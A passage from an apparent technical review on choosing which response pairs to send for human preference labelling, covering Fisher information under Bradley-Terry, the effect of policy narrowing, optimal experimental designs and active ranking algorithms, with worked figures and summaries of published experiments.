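| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,100 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 1,700 | 0.063 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 510 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 | 1.44 | 70 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 600 | 6.25 | 16 |

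The information a comparison gives about the weight on accuracy rises with the distance $d$, peaks near $d=2.4$ and then falls. At small distances, the labeller's choice is close to a coin flip whatever the weight is. At $d=0.1$, doubling the weight from 1 to 2 would raise the more accurate response's winning rate only from 52.5% to 55%, and detecting that difference would take a great many labels. At large distances, the more accurate response wins almost every time under either weight. The peak is where $d(2p-1)=2$, and there the more accurate response wins about 92% of the time. Under the Thurstone model with unit noise, the peak is near 1.57, where the more accurate response wins 94% of the time. That distance is about 2.5 in Bradley-Terry units, so the two models lead to nearly the same choice of pair.

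The best pair for learning about accuracy is far from a tie, even though $p(1-p)$ is largest at a tie. The label depends on the weight for accuracy only if the two responses differ in accuracy, and any such difference also creates a reward gap. The gains from a larger difference outweigh the losses from a more predictable label until the reward gap reaches 2.4.

Warmth has no such trade-off. Labels on a tied pair split evenly at every distance, but at a large distance an even split is strong evidence that people don't care about warmth. If they did care, with a weight of 0.5, the warmer response would win 92% of the time at $d=5$, and a 50–50 split would soon rule that out. At $d=0.1$ it would win only 51.2% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. A tied pair at $d=5$ therefore carries 2,500 times as much information as one at $d=0.1$.

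The information keeps rising with distance indefinitely only if people are exactly indifferent to warmth. If the true weight on warmth were 0.1, the information would peak at about 44, at a distance of 24, where the reward gap is again 2.4. In general, the less a feature matters, the further apart the responses should be to measure its weight.

Most real pairs differ in several features at once. A gap in accuracy makes the label more predictable, so the label provides less information about warmth. Compared with a tie, a gap of 1 leaves 79% of the information about warmth, a gap of 2 leaves 42%, and a gap of 5 leaves less than 3%. Ties can also come from a trade-off. Suppose people weight accuracy and warmth equally, and one response is more accurate by 2 while the other is warmer by 2. The label provides information about how much accuracy people would give up for warmth, but none about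 the sum of the two weights, because the pair would still be tied if people cared twice as much about both.

These figures apply when there are many labels. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, warn that calculations from Fisher information can be unreliable when there are few. Even if the information is positive in every direction, the labels may happen to be perfectly consistent. The likelihood then keeps increasing as the weights grow, so there is no finite best estimate. In the accuracy example at $d=5$, the better response would win all of the first 100 comparisons about half the time. In that case, a developer would know that accuracy mattered but not how much. Researchers usually add a penalty or a prior to keep the estimate finite, but Li and Xu point out that the estimate's size then depends mainly on the penalty.

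### What narrowing does to a random pair

The two responses in a random on-policy pair are independent draws. Let $\mu$ be the average feature vector of the policy's responses to a prompt, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance, which describes how far and in which directions the responses spread around that average. The feature difference is

$$\Delta=\big(\phi(x,y_1)-\mu\big)-\big(\phi(x,y_2)-\mu\big).$$

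Multiplying out $\Delta\Delta^\top$ gives one term for each response, each averaging $\Sigma$, and two cross terms, which average zero because the draws are independent. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta\Delta^\top\big]=2\Sigma.$$

Feng and colleagues prove the same identity for gradients while developing their own sampling method. If the pairs are near-ties, $p(1-p)$ is close to 1/4, so the average information is about $\tfrac14\times2\Sigma=\tfrac12\Sigma$. Because $p(1-p)$ never exceeds 1/4, the average information in a random pair is at most half the covariance, however varied the policy is.

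Covariance scales with the square of the spread of responses. If the spread becomes ten times narrower in every direction, the covariance falls by a factor of 100, and so does the information in a random near-tied pair. A developer would then need 100 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

Pairs that start out lopsided lose less information when a policy narrows, because narrowing also brings them closer to a tie. Suppose that accuracy follows a normal distribution across a policy's responses and again has a weight of 1. With a standard deviation of 1, a random pair carries about 0.20 units of information about the weight, well below the ceiling of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it carries 0.0049, about a fortyfold loss. Narrowing a very wide policy would even increase the information, because with a standard deviation of 10, most pairs are so lopsided that a random one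 carries only 0.09 units. The full hundredfold loss applies to features that barely affect the reward.

Measured narrowing is less than tenfold. Karouzos and colleagues found that average cosine distance in Olmo 3 Think fell from 0.32 to 0.12. For embeddings of length 1, squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the average squared difference also shrank by a factor of about 2.7. If a reward model used those embeddings as its features, near-tied random pairs would carry about 37% as much total information after training as before. This estimate is rough because reward models have their own representations and the narrowing may differ between directions.

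The average can also hide large differences between pairs. In the earlier example of a policy that writes about rivers 95% of the time, the 90% of random pairs that share the metaphor carry no information about whether people like rivers. The other 10% are as informative on that question as they were before the policy narrowed. The average information per pair is about a fifth of what it would be if the policy used rivers half the time, but a developer who could find the mixed pairs would lose no information per label. If all the responses had instead moved closer together by the same proportion, every pair would be less informative, including the best one.

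Using varied prompts only partly makes up for the narrowing of responses. Different prompts can give information about different directions, so a broad set of prompts helps cover all the weights. But each label comes from comparing two responses to the same prompt, so the feature difference depends on how varied the responses to that prompt are. Shen and colleagues also consider comparing responses to different prompts, which avoids this limitation.

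### When some pairs are harder to judge

All these calculations assume that judgements are equally noisy for every pair. Li and Xu make the noise explicit by dividing the reward gap by a scale $\sigma$, which divides the information by $\sigma^2$ at a given $p$. A tie therefore gives a quarter as much information when $\sigma$ doubles. A $\sigma$ shared by every pair does not affect which pairs are best, but one that varies between pairs can change their ranking.

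Near-duplicates might be less noisy than other pairs. Graßhoff and colleagues compare two versions of the Thurstone model for items with several attributes. In the standard version, every attribute adds noise, whether or not the two items share it. In the alternative, a shared attribute makes the same impression in both items and cancels out. If two items differ in one attribute out of ten, the noise variance is then a tenth of what it would be if they differed in all ten, and the label carries ten times as much information about that attribute. But the pair is informative about only one attribute instead of ten. If people are indifferent between all the items, these effects offset each other, so a balanced set of pairs that differ in one attribute is as informative as a set of pairs that differ in all ten, and only identical items give no information.

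This could reduce the effects of narrowing if a policy's responses share more attributes over time but still differ clearly in a few. It would not help if responses still differed in every attribute but by smaller amounts, because in this model the noise depends on whether an attribute differs, not on how much.

Other pairs may be noisier than they look because the difference between the responses is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes these pairs from those that are hard because the responses are close. In its model, the labeller's log odds are the true reward gap multiplied by an attention factor $a$, plus any default tendency towards one response. The comparison's information about the true gap is $a^2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of the observed choice.

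If a pair has a true gap of 2 and an attention factor of 0.05, the better response wins 52.5% of the time, ignoring default tendencies. It would win just as often if the gap were 0.1 and labellers paid full attention, but each label would then carry 400 times more information about the gap. By Xing's bound, a developer would need at least 325 labels to identify the better response in the low-attention pair with at most a 5% chance of error, compared with at least two if the gap were still 2 and labellers paid full attention. The developer cannot tell a small gap from low attention using the labels alone, because both produce the same win rate. A developer who ignores attention would treat the pair as a near-tie and, if the features differ a lot, as one of the most informative pairs available.

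The evidence that attention varies this much is indirect. In 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, Xing found more circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) than chance would produce under Bradley-Terry. Uneven attention would cause this, but so could pooling votes across people and prompts. Xing proposes experiments that vary how much time people have to judge, what information they see and whether an AI assists them.

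## What do optimal designs for paired comparisons recommend?

Each label measures only one direction in the space of reward weights, so a developer has to choose pairs as a set. Two pairs can each be very informative and still measure the same thing twice. The theory of optimal design treats the labelling budget as something to divide among the candidate pairs. A *design* gives pair $i$ a share $w_i$ of the labels, and the shares sum to one. Because information adds up over independent labels, the average information per label is

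$$M(w)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top,$$

and $N$ labels provide $N$ times as much. A label spent on one pair is not available for another, so usually no design is best in every direction. Statisticians therefore choose one number that summarizes the matrix and optimize that.

### What D-, A- and G-optimality protect against

*D-optimality* maximizes the determinant of $M(w)$, which minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights around the estimate. The determinant is zero if any direction goes unmeasured, so a D-optimal design never leaves out a direction that the candidate pairs can measure. *A-optimality* minimizes the average variance of the estimated weights, which protects against large errors in individual weights. *G-optimality* minimizes the largest variance of the predicted reward gap over all candidate pairs, to avoid badly misjudging any of them. The Stanford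 course also covers *E-optimality*, which minimizes the variance in the worst-measured direction.

These criteria can lead to very different budgets. Suppose every pair is close to a tie and the pool has two kinds of pair. Some differ only in formality, by 1, and the others differ only in humour, by 0.2. With 1,000 labels, the designs and their standard errors are:

| Criterion | Labels on formality / humour | Error in formality weight | Error in humour weight | Error in predicted gap, formality pair | Error in predicted gap, humour pair |
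|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D and G | 500 / 500 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| A | 167 / 833 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| E | 38 / 962 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

A- and E-optimality put most of the labels into humour because the responses hardly differ in it, which makes its weight hard to estimate. D- and G-optimality split the labels evenly, since a poorly known weight on humour does little harm when the responses differ so little in it. As a policy narrows, A- and E-optimality would put more and more labels into features that have almost stopped varying. But if a later policy wrote responses that differed in humour by 1, the weights estimated from the D-optimal design would predict their reward gaps with an error of 0.45, compared with 0.35 for the A-optimal design.

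D-optimality is particularly popular in work on language models, according to the survey in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). Shen and colleagues prefer it because it does not require inverting the information matrix, as A-optimality does, or listing the responses whose rewards the developer wants to predict, as G-optimality does.

D and G agree in the example because of a theorem Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published in 1960. In a linear model with equally noisy measurements, a design is D-optimal exactly when it is G-optimal. For such a design, the largest value of $\Delta_i^\top M^{-1}\Delta_i$ (with the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ left out of $M$) equals the number of weights $d$. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, by Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, extends the theorem to lists of several answers and shows that some optimal design uses at most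 $d(d+1)/2$ lists, however large the pool is. With 100 features, that limit is 5,050 lists.

For Bradley-Terry, the equivalence holds only in a modified form. Kahle and colleagues give the condition for a fixed set of items, and the same condition applies with features. A design is D-optimal at a given set of rewards if and only if every candidate pair satisfies

$$p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i^\top M^{-1}\Delta_i\le d,$$

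with equality for every pair that receives labels. After $N$ labels, the variance of a predicted reward gap can therefore be as large as $d/(N\,p_i(1-p_i))$. At a gap of 5, this limit is 38 times higher than at a tie. The design still predicts well who will win, because a large error in a lopsided gap barely changes the winning probability. But policy optimization uses the rewards themselves, and divides any error in them by $\beta$. A D-optimal design can thus predict labels accurately while leaving large errors in the rewards of very good or very bad responses.

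### Comparisons as a network

In the classical case of a fixed set of $m$ items, a design is a weighted graph in which each item is a point and each compared pair is a line between two points. The line between items $i$ and $j$ has strength $w_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})$, the share of labels multiplied by the information in each. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, use a nineteenth-century theorem by Kirchhoff to write the determinant as

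$$\det M=\sum_{T}\ \prod_{(i,j)\in T} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij}),$$

where $T$ runs over the spanning trees, the sets of $m-1$ lines that connect all the items without forming a loop. If the graph falls into two separate parts, it has no spanning tree and the determinant is zero. No number of labels within each part can then show how the parts compare.

A weak connection is nearly as bad. Suppose only one compared pair links two groups of eight responses, and that pair is a near-tie with ten labels. Those labels provide 2.5 units of information, so the standard error of the reward gap across the pair is about 0.63. More labels within either group would not reduce it. Variances add along a chain of comparisons, and extra routes between two items reduce the error.

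If four responses A, B, C and D are in order of quality, with a reward gap of 2 between neighbours, a label comparing two neighbours has an information factor $p(1-p)$ of 0.105. The factor falls to 0.018 for responses two places apart and to 0.0025 for A against D. The D-optimal design compares only neighbours, with a third of the labels on each of A–B, B–C and C–D.

The chain is better even for estimating the gap between A and D. With 300 labels, 100 on each link, the standard error of that gap is 0.53. If all 300 labels compared A with D directly, the standard error would be 1.16, and about half the time D would win no comparisons, so the gap would have no finite estimate.

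Under Kahle and colleagues' condition, the chain is optimal for four equally spaced responses once the gap between neighbours reaches about 1.06, at which the better of the two wins 74% of the time. If all four are tied, the best design gives each of the six pairs a sixth of the labels. The table shows how many labels several designs need to match the best design's determinant.

| Design | Neighbours 2 apart | All four tied |
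|---|---|---|
| Chain A–B–C–D | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| All six pairs equally | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| B against each of the others | 1.81 | 1.26 |
| Chain A–C–B–D | 3.28 | 1.26 |

Kahle and colleagues prove that comparing every response with a single reference response is never D-optimal for four or more responses. When a D-optimal design for $m$ responses uses only $m-1$ pairs, those pairs always form a chain.

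The advantage of a tailored design grows as rewards spread out. As the gaps between the rewards of four responses grow, dividing labels equally among all pairs eventually takes twice as many labels as the best chain. For $m$ widely spaced responses, the factor is $m/2$, or 8 for sixteen responses. Röttger and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations, where the optimal design used fewer comparisons on average and an equal division became less efficient as they drew more widely spread rewards.

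Narrowing has the opposite effect because it brings the rewards closer together. If responses were just separate items, each with its own reward, dividing labels equally would become nearly optimal as the policy narrowed, so careful selection would gain almost nothing. Any large gain from selection therefore has to come from differences in the features.

### The best design depends on the answer

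The best design depends on the order of A, B, C and D, but a developer who knew that order would not need to pay for labels. A developer who had B and C the wrong way round would choose the chain A–C–B–D, which needs 3.28 times as many labels as the right chain and twice as many as an equal division. Statisticians call a design *locally optimal* if it is best for one assumed set of rewards.

A developer can avoid the problem by treating every pair as a tie, which removes $p_i(1-p_i)$ from the calculation. *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (Guo, Dy and colleagues, 2019) does this by approximating logistic regression with linear regression. Mukherjee and colleagues reach a similar rule by replacing the unknown factors with a lower bound. The developer can then compute the whole design before collecting any labels, which suits a contract with fixed deliveries.

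*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) argues that designs based on a linear approximation are not guaranteed to be optimal. How far they fall short depends on the reward gaps between responses. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the feature vectors and the weights have length at most 1, so no reward gap can exceed 2 and the factor that the approximation ignores varies by at most 2.4 times. With gaps of up to 5, it would vary by 38 times. The approximation does little harm on a narrow policy, where most pairs are near-ties.

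A Bayesian design averages the criterion over a range of plausible rewards. Suppose the developer is sure that A is best and D is worst, but unsure about B and C. The chain A–B–C–D then has a higher average log determinant than an equal division only if the developer is at least 59% sure that B is better than C. Shen and colleagues describe a simpler Bayesian adjustment that adds a constant to the information in every direction, as if some evidence were already available. This keeps the determinant above zero when there are fewer labels than features.

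Sequential designs use early labels to improve the choice of later comparisons. Kahle and colleagues suggest running a screening experiment to estimate the rewards roughly, then using the design that is best for those estimates. With language models, developers usually repeat the cycle, in which they fit the reward model, substitute its estimates $\hat p_i$ for the unknown probabilities, select a batch, obtain the labels and fit again. If the first reward model is badly wrong, the first batch can be worse than an equal division, as with the chain A–C–B–D.

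### From a fixed list to a language model

To apply these methods to a language model, a developer needs features. Shen and colleagues feed an embedding of each prompt and response into a small network with three hidden layers. They treat the last hidden layer's output as $\phi(x,y)$ and the final layer's weights as $\eta$. If everything below the final layer is held fixed, the reward is linear in $\eta$, so the formulas above apply.

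Checking every possible batch is out of the question, because even choosing 50 pairs out of 3,000 allows more than $10^{100}$ combinations. Greedy selection builds the batch one pair at a time. If $H$ is the information collected so far, including any prior, adding pair $i$ raises the logarithm of the determinant by

$$\log\!\big(1+\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\Delta_i^\top H^{-1}\Delta_i\big).$$

The rule selects the pair with the largest gain, adds its information to $H$ and recalculates the gains. Suppose $H$ starts at 1 in every direction. A tied pair whose responses are 2 apart gains $\log 2$, about 0.69. A second such pair in the same direction gains only 0.41, because the first has already measured that direction. Any tied pair more than 1.41 apart in a direction not yet measured would now be a better choice.

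Guo and colleagues use a general theorem about diminishing returns to show that greedy selection achieves at least $1-1/e$, about 63%, of the largest possible gain in the log determinant. Their faster version of the algorithm chose comparisons from more than 100 million candidates with 400 features in under an hour, while the plain version would need more than ten days. Computing the design for the 7,680 candidate pairs in one of Asghari and colleagues' batches would cost little compared with the labels.

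The Frank-Wolfe algorithm finds the shares $w_i$. It starts with initial shares, calculates $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\Delta_i^\top M^{-1}\Delta_i$ for every pair, and moves a little of the budget to the pair with the highest value. When no value exceeds $d$, the Kiefer-Wolfowitz condition holds and the design is optimal. The developer then rounds the shares to whole labels or draws pairs at random in those proportions.

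Shen and colleagues use a quicker approximation. They score each pair by how sensitive the whole pool's determinant is to that pair's share, then select the highest-scoring pairs all at once. Two identical pairs get the same score, so this rule can select both, whereas greedy selection would score the second lower after choosing the first.

Within a batch, the developer can update $H$ but not $\hat p_i$. The amount of information in a comparison depends on the pair, not on which response wins, so greedy selection can avoid redundant pairs before any labels come back.

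### What the experiments found

Mukherjee and colleagues tested their non-adaptive design on 2,000 questions from Nectar, a public dataset, with five answers each. They reduced each question and answer embedding to ten numbers, then multiplied each question number by each answer number to get 100 features. After 150 rankings, their design made as few ordering errors as the next best method made after 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's comparison data, with two answers each and 36 features, it needed 300 labels to do as well as the next best method did with 1,000.

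These savings come from simulations in which the model of preferences was exactly right. The team fitted a linear reward to the labels in each dataset, then simulated new labels from that fitted model, using the same features as the design. The experiment shows that the design works when its assumptions hold, but it does not test what happens when people judge by something the features do not capture.

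Random selection can do much worse if informative pairs are rare. In an example adapted from Mukherjee and colleagues, only one question out of 2,000 provides any information about a particular feature. A hundred random draws would include that question about 5% of the time. If the other questions all measured a single direction, a D-optimal design would give that one question half the labels. This helps only if the feature matters for the responses users will see.

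Shen and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice because the reward is nonlinear and the network is retrained after every batch. They used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which made 22,500 pairs, and tested eight rules for selecting a batch of 125 to 1,000 pairs to label from 20,000 of these. They then measured how well the reward model ranked 500 new responses to each test prompt, and how good the response it scored highest was.

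D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results, both with and without an adjustment for earlier labels, and it outperformed the version that ignores $\hat p_i$. Mukherjee and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from a more adaptive design when people compared two answers at a time. Both findings can hold if the candidate pairs in the Shen experiments had a wider range of reward gaps than those in the Mukherjee experiments.

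*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same ideas to DPO. It treats the policy's last layer as linear and greedily chooses comparisons to maximize the log determinant of its information matrix. To save computation, it re-estimates the policy only after 2, 4, 8, 16 labels and so on, and considers 256 random candidates at a time. A variant selects from comparisons that people have already labelled, which saves training time instead of labels.

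They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the largest error in the policy's log odds of preferring one response shrinks like $d/\sqrt n$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels. The proof assumes that the log-linear policy is correct and the prompts and responses are diverse enough. Quadrupling the labels halves the bound, but it is weak when there are many features. Ignoring constants, it falls below 1 only when $n$ exceeds $d^2$, which is 10,000 labels for 100 features and almost 17 million for 4,096.

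Active Preference Optimization (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly picks the prompt and response pair about which its current estimate is most uncertain. Under Bradley-Terry with a linear reward, the gap between the final policy's expected reward and the best possible is guaranteed to shrink like $1/\sqrt T$ for $T$ labels. Das and colleagues also construct a problem in which choosing prompts uniformly at random leaves a gap that does not shrink. Kveton and colleagues point out that several papers in this area, including this one, analyse one algorithm and propose another for practical use, so the guarantee may not cover the version that a developer would run.

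*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) avoids the linear assumption. Its features are gradients, which describe how each response's implicit reward would change if training adjusted the language model's parameters. The full gradients are far too large to store, so the method computes them only for a small set of added parameters and compresses them to 8,192 numbers. It then picks the pair whose gradient difference is largest in directions that earlier pairs have not covered. This rule does not use $\hat p_i$, so it does not favour close pairs over lopsided ones.

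Each round, the team drew 1,000 prompts, used the current model to generate three responses to each, and selected 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. They tested three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on summarization and long-form question answering. ActiveDPO generally achieved the highest average reward, although in one setting the methods were about equal by the last round. A competing rule that favours large differences in estimated reward did well on the Gemma model but worse than random selection on Llama 2.

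The comparison with Active Preference Optimization is less fair. Lin and colleagues ran that method in its original form, which does not generate new responses as the model improves, while ActiveDPO chose from newly generated ones. Some of the difference between the two methods' results may therefore come from the responses rather than the selection rule.

None of these three teams asked people to label the selected pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated labels from a fitted model, while Shen and colleagues and Lin and colleagues got them from reward models. The ActiveDPO team used the same reward model to grade the trained policies, so a policy that learned the reward model's quirks would have scored well. All three experiments provide evidence about how to learn efficiently from a consistent judge. If people supplied the labels, those for a design that concentrates on close pairs would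 be noisier and more biased.

### What happens when the features move

When we compute a design on the last layer, we assume that the layers below it stay fixed, but training on the new labels changes them. Pairs that covered every direction before training may therefore miss some afterward.

Suppose the current network represents detail and length as a single direction. The pool has pairs that differ in detail, which are 1.2 apart in the network's features, and pairs that differ in length, which are 1 apart. If all the pairs are near-ties, the D-optimal design uses every label on pairs that differ in detail. Training then separates detail and length into two directions, and the labels contain no information about length. An equal mix of pairs would have provided 15% less information under the old features but would have covered both directions under the new ones.

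If there is still money for labels, the developer can recalculate the information in the old labels with the new features, find the gap, and fill it with the next batch. This requires the stored pairs, because a running total of the old information matrix would still be in the old coordinates. Lin and colleagues recompute the gradients of all earlier pairs whenever the model changes. Under a contract with six weekly deliveries, a developer would have only five chances to make such a correction.

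Lin and colleagues provide some evidence that the best pairs to compare depend on the current model. They fine-tuned two copies of the same 2-billion-parameter model on different halves of a dataset, then trained each copy on three sets of comparisons. One set gave the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other. But the two copies had also learned different things, so they may have needed different data even if their features were similar. Consecutive versions of one model would normally differ less than these two copies did.

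Shen and colleagues found that D-optimal selection worked better with smaller batches, as expected if designs go out of date when the features move. Smaller batches also refresh the estimates $\hat p_i$ more often and reduce repetition within a batch, which could also explain the result. The other rules, including those that use the same last-layer features, showed no clear trend with batch size, which is evidence against feature movement as the main explanation. Neither team compared a design recomputed every round with one fixed at the start, so their results do not show how many labels this movement wastes.

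Mukherjee and colleagues keep the embeddings fixed, which prevents the problem but limits the design to differences that the embeddings already represent. Shen and colleagues suggest that last-layer designs work because modern embeddings are already close to linear in reward, and they acknowledge that the method depends on informative features. This dependence matters more when the policy is narrow, because the remaining differences may be subtle.

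## What do active ranking algorithms add?

Active ranking algorithms are designed to reach a correct decision, such as the order of a set of items, the best item, or the better response in each pair, whereas optimal designs are meant to make the estimated rewards precise. Once the labels have shown that A beats B, the size of the gap no longer matters, and the algorithm can use the remaining labels on other comparisons. An algorithm's *label complexity* is the number of labels it needs to reach its decision with a stated probability of success.

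### The price of a close call

Suppose a share $p$ of labellers prefers response A to response B, and a developer wants to know which one the majority prefers. After $n$ independent labels, a 95% interval around the expected share excludes one half once

$$n>\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

| Share preferring A | Reward gap under Bradley-Terry | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 | 12 |
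| 60% | 0.41 | 92 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 380 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 2,400 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 9,600 |

Near a tie, the number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples that number. With 20,000 labels, a developer could settle about 52 pairs on which people split 55–45. These figures are a little optimistic. The majority of a pair's labels would match the majority preference 97.5% of the time, but the observed share varies, so an interval around it would still include one half in about half of all attempts.

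A developer who checks after every label and stops at the first clear result needs wider confidence intervals, because each check is another opportunity for a clear result to appear by chance. The number of labels needed by each algorithm below follows some version of this inverse-square rule, but the algorithms differ in which nearly equal options they have to tell apart.

### Sorting with unreliable labels

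If every label were correct, a sorting algorithm would order a set of items with the fewest comparisons. Quicksort picks an item at random, compares all the others with it, splits them into a better group and a worse group, and then repeats the process within each group. For sixteen responses this takes about 51 comparisons on average, out of 120 possible pairs, because the other results follow from the comparisons already made. For example, if A beat the chosen item and B lost to it, A must be better than B.

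A wrong label breaks this chain of inference, but *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning* (Maystre and Grossglauser, 2015) showed that the damage is limited. The paper measured error by displacement, the sum of how many places each item is from its true rank. A label that wrongly reverses two items $k$ places apart adds at most $2k$ to the displacement. Under Bradley-Terry, most wrong labels involve items of similar quality, which are usually only a few places apart.

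Quicksort still needs on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons to sort $n$ items, regardless of errors in the comparisons. If neighbouring items have an average reward gap of $1/\lambda$, the expected displacement is at most $2\lambda(\lambda+1)$ places per item. This bound is 4 places when the average gap is 1 but 220 when it is 0.1, which is uninformative for a list of sixteen, where no item can move more than 15 places. Simulations suggest that displacement grows in proportion to $\lambda$ rather than $\lambda^2$, but a narrower policy still makes a single sort less reliable.

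Repeating the sort and combining the results puts nearly every item in exactly the right place after about $\lambda^2n\log^6n$ comparisons, while random selection needs on the order of $n^2$. If the constants were equal and $\lambda$ were 1, sorting would need fewer comparisons only for lists of more than 24 million items, so the experiments give better reasons to sort than these rates do.

Maystre and Grossglauser tested active ranking algorithms on 225,000 comparisons taken from 5,000 people's rankings of sushi, which covered 100 types. Whenever an algorithm requested a pair, they drew one of the recorded answers for that pair. After about 1,000 comparisons, repeated sorting was as accurate as Bayesian methods that chose each pair for its expected information. Sorting selected 10,000 pairs in a fraction of a second, while the Bayesian methods took hours. In a simulation based on 6,120 animated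 images, a related algorithm called Mergesort needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

*Uncertainty sampling*, which always compares the two items whose estimated rewards are closest, did worse on the sushi data as the budget grew. It repeatedly selected from a small set of pairs whose items were hard to tell apart. On the image data, a version that needed less computation, comparing each item with its nearest neighbours, produced five times the displacement of random selection. Seeking out close pairs can waste labels even under the Bradley-Terry model, in which a comparison is most informative when two distinct items are tied.

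### When features rule out most orders

Sorting treats items as unrelated. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, assume that each item is a known point in a space of $d$ dimensions, and that a person prefers items closer to some unknown ideal point. A reward that is linear in the items' coordinates is a special case. Each comparison shows which side of a boundary the ideal point is on, and the answers together confine it to a small region.

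Most orders become impossible under this assumption. Without it, 16 items have about 21 trillion possible orders, so a method needs at least 45 yes-or-no answers to guarantee finding the right one. In two dimensions only 6,701 orders remain, which lowers that minimum to 13. For large $n$, the number of possible orders of $n$ items in $d$ dimensions grows like $n^{2d}$.

The algorithm of Jamieson and Nowak adds items one at a time and requests a label only if the earlier answers do not already imply it. After it has placed $k$ items, the chance that it needs a label for a given comparison with the next item is at most proportional to $d/k^2$. There are $k$ such comparisons, so the new item needs about $d/k$ labels, and summing over all $n$ items gives on the order of $d\log n$ labels. If the pairs were chosen at random, nearly all $n(n-1)/2$ would have to be labeled to determine the order.

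This saving assumes that every label is correct. If each label is wrong with probability $q$ and the developer can take a majority vote of independent answers, the number of labels needed rises to about $d\log^2 n/(1-2q)^2$. The factor $1/(1-2q)^2$ is 4 when a quarter of the labels are wrong and 100 when 45% are. Under Bradley-Terry, error rates would tend to rise as the algorithm progresses, because the comparisons still open are those whose boundary passes through the small region that remains, so the person is nearly indifferent between the two items.

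Jamieson and Nowak also consider a person who would give the same wrong answer every time a comparison was repeated. In that case, their algorithm asks the person to compare the two items with others that probably lie between them, and takes a vote over the results. They tested it on 100 audio signals that people had rated for similarity. With a three-dimensional representation, the algorithm requested 18.5% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 29% of the human judgements. The representation disagreed with 21% even when fitted to all the similarity ratings. More comparisons could have removed at most 8 percentage points of the disagreement, because the rest came from features that did not capture what people heard.

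### Dropping items once they are settled

A developer may want only the best few responses, not a full ranking. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) scores each item by its probability of beating a randomly chosen opponent. In every round, the algorithm compares each unsettled item with a random opponent and updates the item's share of wins. When an item's estimated score is far enough above or below the cutoff for the top group, the algorithm assigns it to that group or the rest and stops choosing opponents for it.

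Let $\delta_i$ be the distance between the score of item $i$ and the nearest score on the other side of the cutoff. Finding the top group among $n$ items then takes on the order of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\delta_i^2}$$

labels, up to logarithmic factors. The best scheme that fixes its comparisons in advance needs about $n/\delta_{\min}^2$, where $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest of these distances, because it treats every item as if it were as close to the cutoff as the two on either side of it.

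For finding the top four of sixteen items with scores spaced $s$ apart, the adaptive total is $3/s^2$ and the fixed total is $16/s^2$, so adaptive selection reduces the total by roughly a factor of five. It gives no reduction if the top four share one score and the other twelve share a lower one, because every item is then equally far from the cutoff.

The constants also affect how many comparisons are needed. With sixteen items and a 5% chance of failure, the intervals in the proof would require about 20,600 comparisons to place an item whose score is 0.1 from the nearest one across the cutoff. Heckel, Shah and colleagues describe these intervals as very conservative, and the narrower ones they used in their simulations would require about 880.

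Their algorithm does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that assuming the model, even when it is true, could reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided no comparison's outcome is close to certain. Comparisons between a narrow policy's responses usually meet that condition, since the responses are close in reward. When outcomes are nearly certain, sorting takes far fewer comparisons.

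Algorithms that rely on the Bradley-Terry model can also perform badly when the model doesn't hold. Heckel, Shah and colleagues simulated ten items whose winning probabilities followed Bradley-Terry, then replaced a fraction of those probabilities with random numbers. Their algorithm still found the item with the highest score. Two algorithms that relied on Bradley-Terry or similar assumptions needed many more comparisons and often chose the wrong item, even when the departure from the model was small.

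### When is a gap too small to matter?

Many of the comparisons needed to find an exact top group are spent on items close to the cutoff, even though confusing two nearly equal items does little harm. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018) allows $h$ wrong items in a top group of $k$. The algorithm then only has to separate the items ranked $k-h$ and above from those ranked $k+h+1$ and below, and can assign the items in between arbitrarily.

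Allowing one mistake when finding the top four of sixteen evenly spaced items lowers the theoretical number of labels from $3/s^2$ to about $0.76/s^2$, roughly a quarter as many. In a simulation based on a survey about 263 environmental proposals for New York City, the number of comparisons needed to find the top 35 fell roughly in proportion to $h$.

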